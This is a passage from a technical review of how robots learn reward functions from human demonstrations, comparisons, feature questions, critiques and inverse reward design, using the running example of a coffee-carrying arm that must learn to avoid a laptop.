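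A comparable experiment with the robot would let participants use their own preferences and ask about those separately. The robot would also sometimes express uncertainty about an object that hardly anyone cares about, such as the apple. If people start steering round the apple too, the robot should give less weight to the wide paths they take round the laptop. A simpler safeguard is to ask people first whether the feature matters, as Merker and colleagues suggest.

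### When the person knows but can't show it

Naming a feature can correct inattention, but a person may also have trouble controlling the arm, or may not know what makes a good demonstration. Some of this can be taught. In an online experiment, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) scored novice teachers on the quality of their demonstrations, and found that this guidance improved both the demonstrations and the learner's performance. ASQ's message gives no such feedback and doesn't make clear what to show, which is why some participants ended up closer to the laptop or the person than they had without guidance. If the reward is linear in distance, these closer paths can only count as weaker evidence that distance matters. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the behaviour along with its name.

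In the follow-up study, Merker and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own method: it requires another demonstration from someone who already struggled to convey the feature. A person who can't keep a cup level while guiding a robot's seven joints past a laptop may still know at once which of two finished paths they prefer.

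## Asking the person to compare two behaviours

A comparison query shows a person two trajectories and asks which they prefer. In the coffee task, the robot might play two animations of the arm crossing the table, with the cup passing 40 cm from the laptop in one and 10 cm in the other. Because the robot picks both trajectories, it can show a difference in clearance that the person's demonstrations never isolated.

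To learn from the answer, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, is the noisily rational model restricted to two trajectories:

P(A preferred to B | θ) = exp(θ·φ(A)) / [exp(θ·φ(A)) + exp(θ·φ(B))]

Anything A and B share cancels out. The denominator has only two terms, whereas for a demonstration the learner has to approximate a sum over every path the arm could have taken.

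### What an answer is worth

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate the trajectories it asked about. After each answer, the program updated its probability distribution over the reward's weights, then chose the next question to rule out as much of the remaining volume of candidate weights as possible. In simulated driving, this found the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

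*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. For a choice between two trajectories, the method in effect maximises 1 − (p_A² + p_B²), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities the robot gives to the two answers. This score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Two identical trajectories therefore get the maximum score, even though the robot learns nothing from the person's choice between them. In a less extreme case, a robot that knows only that someone's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask them to choose between two nearly identical speeds, such as 4.9 and 5.1.

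Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, averaged over its belief about them, and it represents the person's own indecision. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the robot would learn nothing from asking.

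Suppose the robot believes that the weight on laptop clearance is either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and it shows the person two trajectories that differ by one unit of clearance. Both answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. A person with either weight would choose the trajectory they prefer 88% of the time, so 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain even if the robot knew the weight. The answer therefore gives the robot about 0.47 bits of information about the weight.

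People who tried both kinds of question found the ones chosen by information gain easier to answer. *CRED* (2026) uses the same criterion, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to rewards computed by a neural network. One objection is that some information about the weights doesn't affect what the robot does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) proposes learning the reward only as far as it affects behaviour, and reports improvements of up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

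### Starting from the demonstrations

An answer to a two-way question gives the robot at most 1 bit of information, however well it chooses the question, and a demonstration usually contains much more. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward and comparisons to refine it. In their simulations, one demonstration followed by ten questions did as well as 30 questions alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a robot-arm reaching task.

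Fifteen people trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot trained with comparisons and thought it did the task better. They didn't find the training significantly easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. Their simulations supported this, though the differences were small. The proof assumes that people demonstrate according to the noisily rational model with a single β, so it doesn't cover a person who ignores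 the laptop.

In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that poorer demonstrations can concentrate the learner's belief further from the true reward, which the comparisons then have to correct.

### When the starting belief is wrong

Ignoring a feature during demonstrations makes the robot undervalue questions about that feature. Suppose the person's true weight on clearance is 2, but they ignored the laptop while demonstrating, and the robot has wrongly narrowed its belief to +0.2 or −0.2. It now predicts that the person will choose almost at random between a wide path and a close one, with odds of about 55 to 45 favouring one or the other depending on the weight. It therefore expects the same question about the laptop to yield only about 0.007 bits, down from 0.47.

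Meanwhile, the robot has narrowed the weight on an upright cup to either 1.5 or 2.5. It expects a question about one unit of uprightness to yield only about 0.019 bits of information, but it expects even less from the laptop question, so it asks about the cup again. It most needs to ask about the laptop, but it is too confident that the answer won't matter.

Forcing the robot to ask about the laptop corrects it only slowly if the person has already given many demonstrations without thinking about the laptop. If those demonstrations split evenly between clear and close paths, the robot's belief about clearance is roughly a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.63 after ten demonstrations and 0.2 after a hundred. Raising the estimate to 1, half its true value, then takes about 17 typical answers after ten demonstrations and about 170 after a hundred. It takes about two if the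 robot starts from a broad belief with a standard deviation of 2.

### Correcting the belief before asking

In their follow-up study, Merker and colleagues propose to remedy this by editing the belief before asking the first question. As in their earlier method, they treat features with high variance as underspecified and use a language model to decide which features are irrelevant. They then fit a Gaussian, a bell curve over all the weights at once, to the belief learned from the demonstrations, and change it differently for each group of features. They call the result an informed prior.

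For well-taught features, the informed prior keeps the means and spreads from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, it has zero precision (the inverse of the squared spread), which makes it flat, so the person's answers alone determine the weight. For irrelevant features, it is centred on zero, and its precision equals the median precision of the well-taught features if the language model's vote is unanimous.

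The table applies these rules to the coffee example after a hundred demonstrations. The figures for the apple are made up.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief from demonstrations (mean ± spread) | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | Well taught | 2.2 ± 0.33 | 2.2 ± 0.33 |
| Distance from the laptop | Underspecified | 0 ± 0.2 | Flat |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0 ± 0.33 |

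Most of the robot's uncertainty is now about the laptop, so the questions with the highest information gain compare trajectories that differ in their distance from the laptop. The robot needs no separate rule to choose these questions. In practice, Merker and colleagues also limit the length of the weight vector to 1, so even a flat prior covers only a bounded range of weights.

The edit can leave some of the original error in place, because it keeps what was learned from the demonstrations about the other features. In the earlier table example, the arm couldn't both keep the cup upright and keep clear of the laptop, so a learner assuming full attention inferred weights of 1.1 for uprightness and −1.1 for clearance. The informed prior would erase the −1.1 but keep 1.1 as its best guess for uprightness, instead of the 2.2 that comes from setting β to zero for clearance. The spread around that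 guess would be wide, since the data fixed only the difference between the weights, so later answers could still correct it.

### Telling the person where to look

*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that questions that are informative for a robot may seem arbitrary and misleading to people. One participant who trained the robot arm for Palan and colleagues found it "tricky" to tell what the comparisons were asking, and suggested that the robot say, for example, which trajectory avoids collisions better.

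Merker and colleagues add an explanation that names the underspecified feature, followed by the request "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The robot then interprets the answer with a separate β for each feature, as it did for demonstrations. β is positive for the named feature and zero for all the others.

Suppose one path keeps clear of the laptop but tips the cup, and the other keeps the cup upright but passes close to the laptop. Someone with a weight of 2 on each feature finds the two paths equally good and picks at random. If the same person judges only the distance from the laptop, they choose the clear path 88% of the time, and the robot can learn from their choice that this distance matters to them.

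People may keep caring about the cup even when the robot asks them to ignore it. Someone who gives the cup a weight of 3 and keeps weighing both features will choose the path that keeps the cup upright but passes close to the laptop about 73% of the time. The robot will take each of those answers as evidence that the person likes having coffee near the laptop. Its selection rule doesn't avoid such pairs, because after an explanation it scores trajectories only by the named features. Showing pairs that differ only in the named features would be safer, if the robot can find them.

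### How well it worked in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested these ideas on the coffee task and on a second task in which a simulated arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person and under a hanging rack. The second task also had four relevant features: the distances from the stove, the person and the rack, and how directly the utensil points at the person. Each scene also contained four irrelevant objects. The simulated people gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two relevant features, then answered comparison queries. There were 20 combinations of ignored features across the two scenes.

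The main baseline was the standard method, which also chose questions by information gain but kept the belief from the demonstrations. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior beat it by 13.0% in normalised reward after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. Gains after so few questions are useful because few people would want to answer dozens.

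Two other baselines help explain the improvement. One chose the questions most informative about the underspecified features but kept the uncorrected belief. It learned more slowly than the informed prior, which fits the arithmetic above, since asking about the laptop isn't enough if the robot hardly changes its estimate in response. The other replaced the original belief with a Gaussian but didn't edit it, and did worse than the standard method. So the approximation hurts performance, but the edits more than make up for it.

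When the demonstrations had neglected two features, the informed prior did about equally well with and without explanations. When the demonstrations had neglected one, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse.

This decline occurs because no guided answer weighs the laptop against the cup. Suppose the two true weights are equal and, with the length limit of 1, should each be about 0.71. As the person keeps choosing wide paths, the estimated weight on clearance grows. If it reaches 0.9, the weight on uprightness can be at most √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, so clearance counts at least twice as much as an upright cup. Removing the length limit would stop the weight on uprightness from shrinking, but the robot still wouldn't learn the right balance without that comparison. With two neglected features, people can at least weigh those two against each other,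 which may be why Merker and colleagues saw no such decline there.

Once the robot knows roughly how much the laptop matters, a question that trades one feature against another becomes more useful than a question about one feature alone. Suppose the robot knows that the weight on uprightness is 2 and that the weight on clearance is either 1 or 3. A question about clearance alone yields about 0.07 bits. A choice between a path that stays clear of the laptop but tips the cup and a path that passes close to it but keeps the cup upright yields about 0.16 bits, but only if the person weighs both features. This is a reason to narrow people's attention at first and widen it later. Merker and colleagues suggest doing so, but leave open when to switch and whether people would find a change of instructions confusing.

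### If the diagnosis is wrong

When the robot wrongly flags a feature as underspecified, the informed prior discards what the robot learned about that feature from the demonstrations. In the simulations, this sometimes made the learned reward worse before the first question than it would have been with the correct diagnosis. This happened, for example, in the coffee task when the demonstrator had ignored height above the table.

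If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it asks a few unnecessary questions. Failing to flag the laptop is likely to be worse, although Merker and colleagues don't discuss this case separately. The robot would keep its misleading belief about the laptop and would be unlikely to ask about it. If it also named some other feature in its explanation, it would set β to zero for the laptop when interpreting the answers. The person then could not correct the belief, even by choosing the wide path every time. This is an argument for flagging a feature when in doubt, at least when a few extra questions are acceptable.

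### The user study

Twelve people took part in the user study, which used a two-by-two design: questions with or without the informed prior, and with or without an explanation. Each participant completed all four conditions. Each condition had one task about the laptop and one about the distance to a person, with ten comparisons per task, so each participant made 80 comparisons. For each comparison, they watched animations of the two trajectories side by side, which they could replay, and clicked on the one they preferred.

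Merker and colleagues used the same simulated initial demonstrations for everyone and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. As in their first user study, they told participants the four objectives. The experiment therefore tested whether a correct prior and a correct explanation help people teach a known reward, not whether a robot could work out what a particular person had neglected.

Under those conditions, the informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the normalised reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both). Their interaction was also significant and positive (p = 0.002), so together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with having neither, the informed prior alone improved the reward by 1.36 standard deviations of the differences between participants, the explanation alone by 1.55, and both together by 5.84. The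 combined effect is so large partly because the study tightly controlled everything except the answers, and it would probably shrink if the demonstrations and diagnosis came from real sessions.

It is a little surprising that the explanation worked on its own, because in the simulations, adding a correct explanation to the standard method made the robot level off at a lower reward than it reached without one. One possible reason is that the simulated people could weigh all four features correctly without direction, which is hard for a real person watching two animated arms. An explanation may therefore make a real person's answers more consistent, even though it takes useful information away from a simulated person. The study didn't measure this directly, and ten questions may also have been too few for the lower plateau to show.

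Participants found explained questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and understood better what they were for (p = 0.026). They didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. Workload scores were lower with an explanation, whichever prior the robot used, while the prior made no difference to them:

| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
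|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The preference ranking showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.231). Some participants welcomed the hint about where to look. Another wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. These comments suggest that at least some people still consider the other features, although the robot sets β to zero for those features, as if people ignored them.

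Participants also had to choose one of the two trajectories, so someone who didn't care about the laptop could only have shown it by choosing inconsistently. Bıyık and colleagues tested questions with an "About Equal" option, which would make indifference easier to spot. With their default setting and two paths that differ by one unit of clearance, their model predicts that an indifferent person would choose this option 46% of the time, compared with 22% for someone who gives clearance a weight of 2. One such answer would be weak evidence, but several would start to distinguish a person who didn't mind about the laptop from one who had overlooked it.

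### Less lifting, but perhaps not less thinking

Merker and colleagues tested whether comparisons are easier than further demonstrations. They compared the explained conditions with data from their earlier study, using the twelve people who had guided a real arm after an explanation. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.205). Leaving out physical demand narrowed the gap to 20.1 against 22.7.

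Comparisons save people the effort of moving the arm, but it isn't clear that they save mental effort. The two groups were small and had different members, and one watched a screen while the other handled a robot.

The behaviours were shown on a screen partly for safety. To learn how much the laptop matters, the robot may need to show the coffee passing right over it, which would risk a spill with a real, full cup. A safety filter on the real arm would block such trajectories, but Merker and colleagues point out that blocking them would bias the learning, since a reward trained only on acceptable behaviour tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

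### A knife in the kitchen

Merker and colleagues also tested learned behaviour on a real Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The true reward favoured staying away from the stove and from a cat, and not pointing the blade at the cat. The demonstrations neglected one of these features at a time. All learning took place offline with a simulated kitchen, and after ten questions the arm carried out the trajectories that scored highest under the learned reward.

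With the informed prior, the knife stayed clear of the cat and the stove and pointed away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, ten questions weren't enough to correct the original belief, so the knife passed noticeably closer to the cat or the stove when the demonstrations had neglected that object.

When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, however, the standard method did about as well, and so did a method that asked random questions. The trajectories covered a wide range of blade angles, so the robot could learn something about pointing from almost any pair. Few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so it was harder to find questions about how to balance the two. A precise diagnosis matters most when useful comparisons are rare, as they were in that case. *CRED* describes finding good pairs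 of trajectories as a major challenge for this kind of learning.

Another problem was that the robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. No number of comparisons between the same trajectories would fix this, because even with the right weight, the feature only loosely matched what a person would mean by keeping away from the stove.

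## Asking about features, corrections and reward functions

A comparison shows which path a person prefers but not why. If the preferred path holds the cup more upright and also stays farther from the laptop, the robot needs more answers to tell which difference mattered. A shortcut is to ask about the laptop directly, and roboticists have been trying versions of this for well over a decade.

### Asking whether a feature matters

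*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. A robot can ask whether it did something correctly, ask for a demonstration, or ask about a feature, such as whether it may pour salt from any height. In the first experiment, volunteers took the robot's role and tried to learn a simple task by questioning an instructor. About 82% of their questions concerned features, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. In the second, people taught a robot by answering its questions and then rated the questions. Georgia Tech reported that 72% of them thought the feature questions were the smartest. Feature questions seem to come naturally to people, but neither figure measures how accurately people answer them.

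The two-stage question that Merker and colleagues proposed in 2026 begins this way and moves on to demonstrations only if the person says yes. They haven't tested it, but the effect of an answer can be calculated. In the earlier example, ten demonstrations left a probability of about 34% that the person cared about the laptop. Suppose 95% of people who care would say yes when asked, as would 20% of people who don't, because the question suggests they should care. A yes then raises the probability to about 71%, and a no lowers it to about 3%.

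A "no" answer is valuable because indifference is hard to demonstrate. Someone who doesn't mind about the laptop has no particular path to show the robot, but can easily say that it doesn't matter. After a "yes", the robot still has to learn how much the laptop matters compared with the cup, which is why the proposal needs its second stage.

People can also be wrong about what they want. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite an earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer a more defensive one. The robot should therefore treat a yes or no answer as evidence, which later choices can outweigh.

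Of the questions in this section, this one addresses an ignored feature most directly, because it makes the person think about the laptop. It still requires the laptop to be on the robot's list. But a yes-or-no question takes only seconds, so the robot could also ask about the heirloom bowl before a language model discards it, though this would mean asking a few unnecessary questions about forks.

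### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Basu and colleagues attached a feature question to each comparison. After choosing between two trajectories, the person says which feature was most responsible for the choice. If all the weights are positive, their model of the answer is:

P(feature i | θ) = exp(β θᵢdᵢ) / [exp(β θ₁d₁) + … + exp(β θₖdₖ)]

Here dᵢ is the size of the difference in feature i between the two trajectories. People tend to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot.

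Suppose a robot shows a person two paths, one upright and clear of the laptop, the other tipped and close to it. The robot has to determine whether the person's weights on uprightness and clearance are 2 and 2, or 2 and 0. A person with either set of weights would very probably choose the first path (98% and 88% of the time, respectively), so that choice multiplies the odds in favour of 2 and 2 by only 1.1. If asked which feature matters more, with β = 1, someone with equal weights would name the laptop half the time, and someone who doesn't care about it would name it 12% of the time. That answer therefore multiplies the odds by 4.2.

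Basu and colleagues tested the idea on driving, with seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. Across 20 simulated preferences, also asking about features led to a more accurate reward for the same number of comparisons, even when the answers were noisy. In a separate study, ten students each answered 20 questions that included the feature question and 20 that didn't. The program learned a reward from each set, and the students then judged the resulting driving in ten new scenes. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time.

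The feature question may also make the comparison easier. In a pilot study, the rationality parameter that best fit people's choices was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. Basu and colleagues suggest this is partly because their algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

Letting people say "I don't know" helped too. For one simulated preference, it raised the probability the learner gave to weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to 0.8. But that probability dropped to 0.23 when the learner also tried to predict "I don't know" answers while choosing its questions. Predicting them made its model of the person more realistic, but apparently interacted badly with volume removal, the rule for selecting questions.

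None of this work tested whether people would name a feature they had earlier ignored, because the learning didn't begin with demonstrations. A list of possible answers that includes the laptop would at least remind them of it. If they still think only of the cup and name that, their answer multiplies the odds that they don't care about the laptop by about 1.8.

### When silence counts as an answer

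Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, went further and drew conclusions from what people leave out. In their example, a forager prefers one mushroom to another and mentions its colour and shape. Because the forager doesn't mention weight, the learner infers that it didn't matter to that choice. It then creates extra comparisons by swapping the two mushrooms' weights and keeping the forager's preference.

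This works well for features that really are irrelevant, but badly for ones the person has forgotten. Suppose someone prefers an upright, clear path to a tipped, close one, and explains only that the cup stays upright. The learner adds an invented comparison in which the same person prefers an upright, close path to a tipped, clear one. If u is the weight on uprightness and c the weight on clearance, the two comparisons together have the probability

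σ(u + c) × σ(u − c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This product stays the same when the sign of c is reversed, and for any given u it is largest when c = 0. The invented comparison therefore pulls the laptop's weight to zero, no matter how much the person would care about the laptop if reminded of it.

A safer part of the method asks the person, for each feature separately, which of the two values they prefer. In the coffee task, the question would be which distance from the laptop is better. The answer is used in a Bradley–Terry model of that feature alone, so the cup can't obscure it. The person also has to think about the laptop to reply.

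In simulations with six mushroom features, the method that combined both parts learned an accurate reward from the fewest examples, especially when only one or three features mattered. It also beat ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real people's descriptions, some as loose as "more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

A study with 36 people supported the simulated results. Twelve answered ordinary comparisons, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described what mattered. Oddly, the second group found it harder to describe their preferences than the first, but the third group did not. This may be due to chance, since the groups were small and made up of different people. The experimenters also gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study provides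 little evidence about features that people overlook.

### Letting people name what matters

A fixed list of features limits what people can tell the robot. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people compare two trajectories on aspects they describe in their own words, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. A single reward model takes the description as input and learns to score trajectories on that aspect. This helps when neither trajectory is better overall. In a toast-serving task, the robot might move the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula in one trajectory, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other.

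Across four tasks on a real robot arm, the resulting policies beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of trajectories using 41 labels, with about five judgements per pair. According to Torne and colleagues, each judgement took roughly half as long as an overall preference, though five judgements still take longer than one overall preference.

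Leaving an aspect unmentioned does less harm here, because it adds nothing to the training loss. The model learns nothing about that aspect, rather than learning that it doesn't matter, but the policy won't optimise it either. The labels also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, people first judged whether each fold happened at all, and only later judged wrinkles and alignment. Someone teaching the coffee robot might likewise not mention the laptop until the robot stops spilling, which is a reason to ask more than once.

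Freeform labels also leave the balance between the laptop and the cup to be decided later. The policy takes a target score for each aspect, and someone has to choose those scores when the robot is deployed. People can therefore adjust the robot's behaviour without retraining it, but the robot doesn't learn which compromise they would want.

Other recent methods use people's words to interpret their choices. In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to estimate a person's preferences from rankings of trajectories and spoken or written feedback. Their method then chooses questions that are informative and easy to answer. They found that the method sped up learning on two benchmarks, one of which involved planning vehicle routes on real maps.

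*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a reason, such as "avoids collisions", to each preference. The model learns to score trajectories on features related to that reason and to rely less on the rest. When accidental correlations in the training data changed, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. This approach could keep the model from giving the laptop a weight that belongs to the cup. But if the person never mentions the laptop, the model could discount it and miss a preference that their choices would otherwise have revealed.

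### Corrections and critiques

People often notice what they want when they see a robot do the opposite. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches a trajectory and suggests one improvement, such as moving farther from the stove. The learner uses a representation trained on both language and trajectories to match the suggestion to differences between trajectories, and treats it as evidence that the reward increases in that direction. The suggestion indicates which feature matters and whether the person wants more or less of it, which a choice between two trajectories alone doesn't.

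Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), asked for less. The person divides the robot's trajectory into good and bad stretches, without having to explain why. The learner assumes that every action in a good stretch is the best available and every action in a bad one isn't:

P(action a is good in state s | R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Z

P(action a is bad in state s | R) = 1 − exp(αQ(s, a)) / Z

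Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Z is the sum of the exponential over all available actions, and α has the same role as β.

Suppose the robot can go round the laptop or straight past it, and going round is better by 2 units for someone who cares. With α = 1, the model predicts that this person would mark the straight action as bad with probability 88%, compared with 50% for someone who is indifferent. One bad mark multiplies the odds that the person cares by 1.8. If the person marks a stretch of five such actions as bad, the learner multiplies the odds by 1.8 five times, for a factor of 17. That is probably too confident, because the person made only one judgement about the whole stretch.

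The program chooses which trajectory to show by expected information gain. It draws candidates from the best policies for various plausible rewards, so that the robot appears to be pursuing a goal. In a small example on a five-by-five grid, a simulated expert labelled one action at a time. The policy loss, or how far the learned behaviour fell short, was 60% after two demonstrations and reached zero after four labels. In larger simulations, the full method compared favourably with random questions and with earlier methods that asked about isolated actions.

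Cui and Niekum's method for choosing critiques was slow to compute. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a faster one, based on how badly the robot's current policy might perform. On eight-by-eight grids with 48 features, the faster method learned less per critique than Cui and Niekum's but more than random selection.

One advantage of critiques is that an ignored feature often causes mistakes in the behaviour the person is judging. For example, a robot that gives the laptop no weight will often carry coffee straight past it. The person may still miss the mistake, or may mark that stretch as bad without showing whether the laptop or the cup's height was the problem. Merker and colleagues' participants often drew the wrong conclusion from watching the robot move. Cui and Niekum's simulated experts did not have this problem because they judged every action by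 the full reward.

### Altered versions of a failure

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) tried to help people see why a robot had failed. Their example is a robot that crashes while fetching a glass mug because it trained only on ceramic and metal ones. A person demonstrates how to fetch the glass mug. A program then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot's existing policy act as the person did, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one. The robot's behaviour in the altered scene is called a counterfactual demonstration.

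The person sees the altered version and says whether the difference should affect the task. If it shouldn't, the program copies the person's demonstration many times with different mug materials and trains the robot on the copies. The answer therefore adds training data instead of changing a belief about weights. If the material should matter, perhaps because the person wanted a mug and considers the glass object a cup, the program makes no copies.

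In a pilot, none of the five unaided participants identified the relevant properties better than chance. In the main study, 20 participants each worked through 12 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, and they identified the cause of failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals. When the changed property mattered to the goal they had been given, they correctly said so 79% of the time. Acting on the other 21% of answers would have taught the robot to ignore a property that mattered.

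The coffee robot has the opposite problem, because it fails by ignoring the laptop rather than by being confused by it. With a zero weight on clearance, it takes the same path whether the table holds a laptop, a book or nothing, so the search would find no change to the laptop that makes the robot's path match the person's. The search would be more likely to identify the laptop if the robot had learned a negative weight and was steering towards it, since removing the laptop would then change the path.

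The underlying question could still help if a robot showed the same path past a laptop and past a book, then asked whether it should behave the same way in both scenes. This would draw the person's attention to the laptop without asking them to diagnose anything. Peng and colleagues didn't test this use.

### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

Sometimes the robot can't ask about the right feature because it can't measure that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) start from a physical correction that the robot's existing features can't explain. The robot then asks the person to teach it the missing feature with a few "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, the person would place the robot's hand above it, where the feature is strong, and guide the hand away to where the feature is absent.

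The method assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace, from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end. A trace of 21 positions therefore gives 210 ordered pairs, each with one position closer to the laptop than the other. The robot can learn far more about this feature from these pairs than from one demonstration of the whole task. If a complete trace is awkward to perform, the person can give the feature's values at the start and end of a partial one, as numbers between 0 and 1.

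The traces need to vary in direction and starting point. If every trace leads from the laptop towards the person beside the table, the robot may learn a feature that mixes distance from the laptop with closeness to the person. Traces in several directions would separate the two. Traces starting at the burners and along the rim of the cooktop might also have kept the knife-carrying robot away from its edge.

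A trace defines a feature but not how much it matters. In the original version, the robot learns that weight from the correction. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to demonstrations. People teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the whole task. The resulting reward generalised better than one that a neural network learned directly from raw descriptions of the scene.

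Feature traces help a robot that can't represent what its teacher cares about, but they are unlikely to uncover something the teacher has forgotten. The original method relies on the teacher knowing what they were trying to correct, so they must have already noticed the problem.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand can leave gaps too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the settings the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

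P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true weights θ.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a grid world called Lavaland. Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map has grass and dirt but no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. If Rob later encounters lava and takes the written reward literally, he has no reason to avoid it. Under inverse reward design, he treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. No path on the training map crosses lava, so Alice would be equally likely to write this reward whatever the true reward for lava is, and Rob's belief about lava does not change.

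Rob can know that the lava's weight is uncertain and still walk through it. Suppose each square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. A shortcut crosses two squares of lava, and the way round takes extra steps that reduce the reward by 4. The lava is worth zero on average, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. A risk-averse planner might compare the worst cases, which are −20 for the shortcut and −4 for the way round, and choose the way round. In the experiments, combining inverse reward design with risk-averse planning kept the robot out of the lava, even when it had to work from raw observations without a ready-made lava feature.

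*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously. The robot can maximise its worst-case reward for each state or for a whole trajectory, or it can measure rewards relative to some baseline. The coffee task shows why the baseline matters. Suppose the weight on clearance could be −2, 0 or 2, and keeping clear of the laptop costs 0.2 in extra distance. The designer can score either clearance (1 for a clear path, 0 for a close one) or closeness (the reverse, with the sign of the weight reversed). For any given weight, both versions make the same path better by the same amount, but the worst cases differ:

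| Feature in the reward | Worst case for the clear path | Worst case for the close path | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | −2.2 | 0 | Close path |
| Closeness | −0.2 | −2 | Clear path |

If the feature is clearance from the laptop, a risk-averse robot carries coffee past the laptop because it is unsure whether clearance is good. Risk-averse planning protects the laptop only if the robot treats leaving the laptop alone as the safe baseline.

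Inverse reward design also works better when a situation was missing from the designer's tests than when the designer overlooked something that was there. If the test table had no laptop, the method correctly remains uncertain about laptops. But if there was a laptop and the designer forgot about it, the method assumes that the designer was content with the close passes that the written reward produced. Suppose β = 1 and the designer can choose a reward that leads to the clear path or one that leads to the close path. Choosing the close path's reward multiplies the odds that the designer doesn't care about clearance, rather than giving it a weight of 2, by about 4.

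*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this one-off inference into a series of questions. The robot offers the designer a set of reward functions and asks which would work best in the training environment. It picks the set for which the answer should be most informative about the true reward, then interprets the answer with the same model as before. The designer doesn't have to write a good reward from scratch, and even a choice between two poor ones can be useful.

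For the coffee robot, the options might be two rewards that give uprightness the same weight but give clearance a weight of 0 or 2. If the laptop sits in a far corner, both rewards produce the same path, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them. If the direct route crosses the laptop, the designer has to choose between a robot that carries coffee over the keyboard and one that goes around it. That choice could remind the designer of a laptop they had forgotten. But the robot will offer it only if careless demonstrations haven't already led it to rule out one of the weights.

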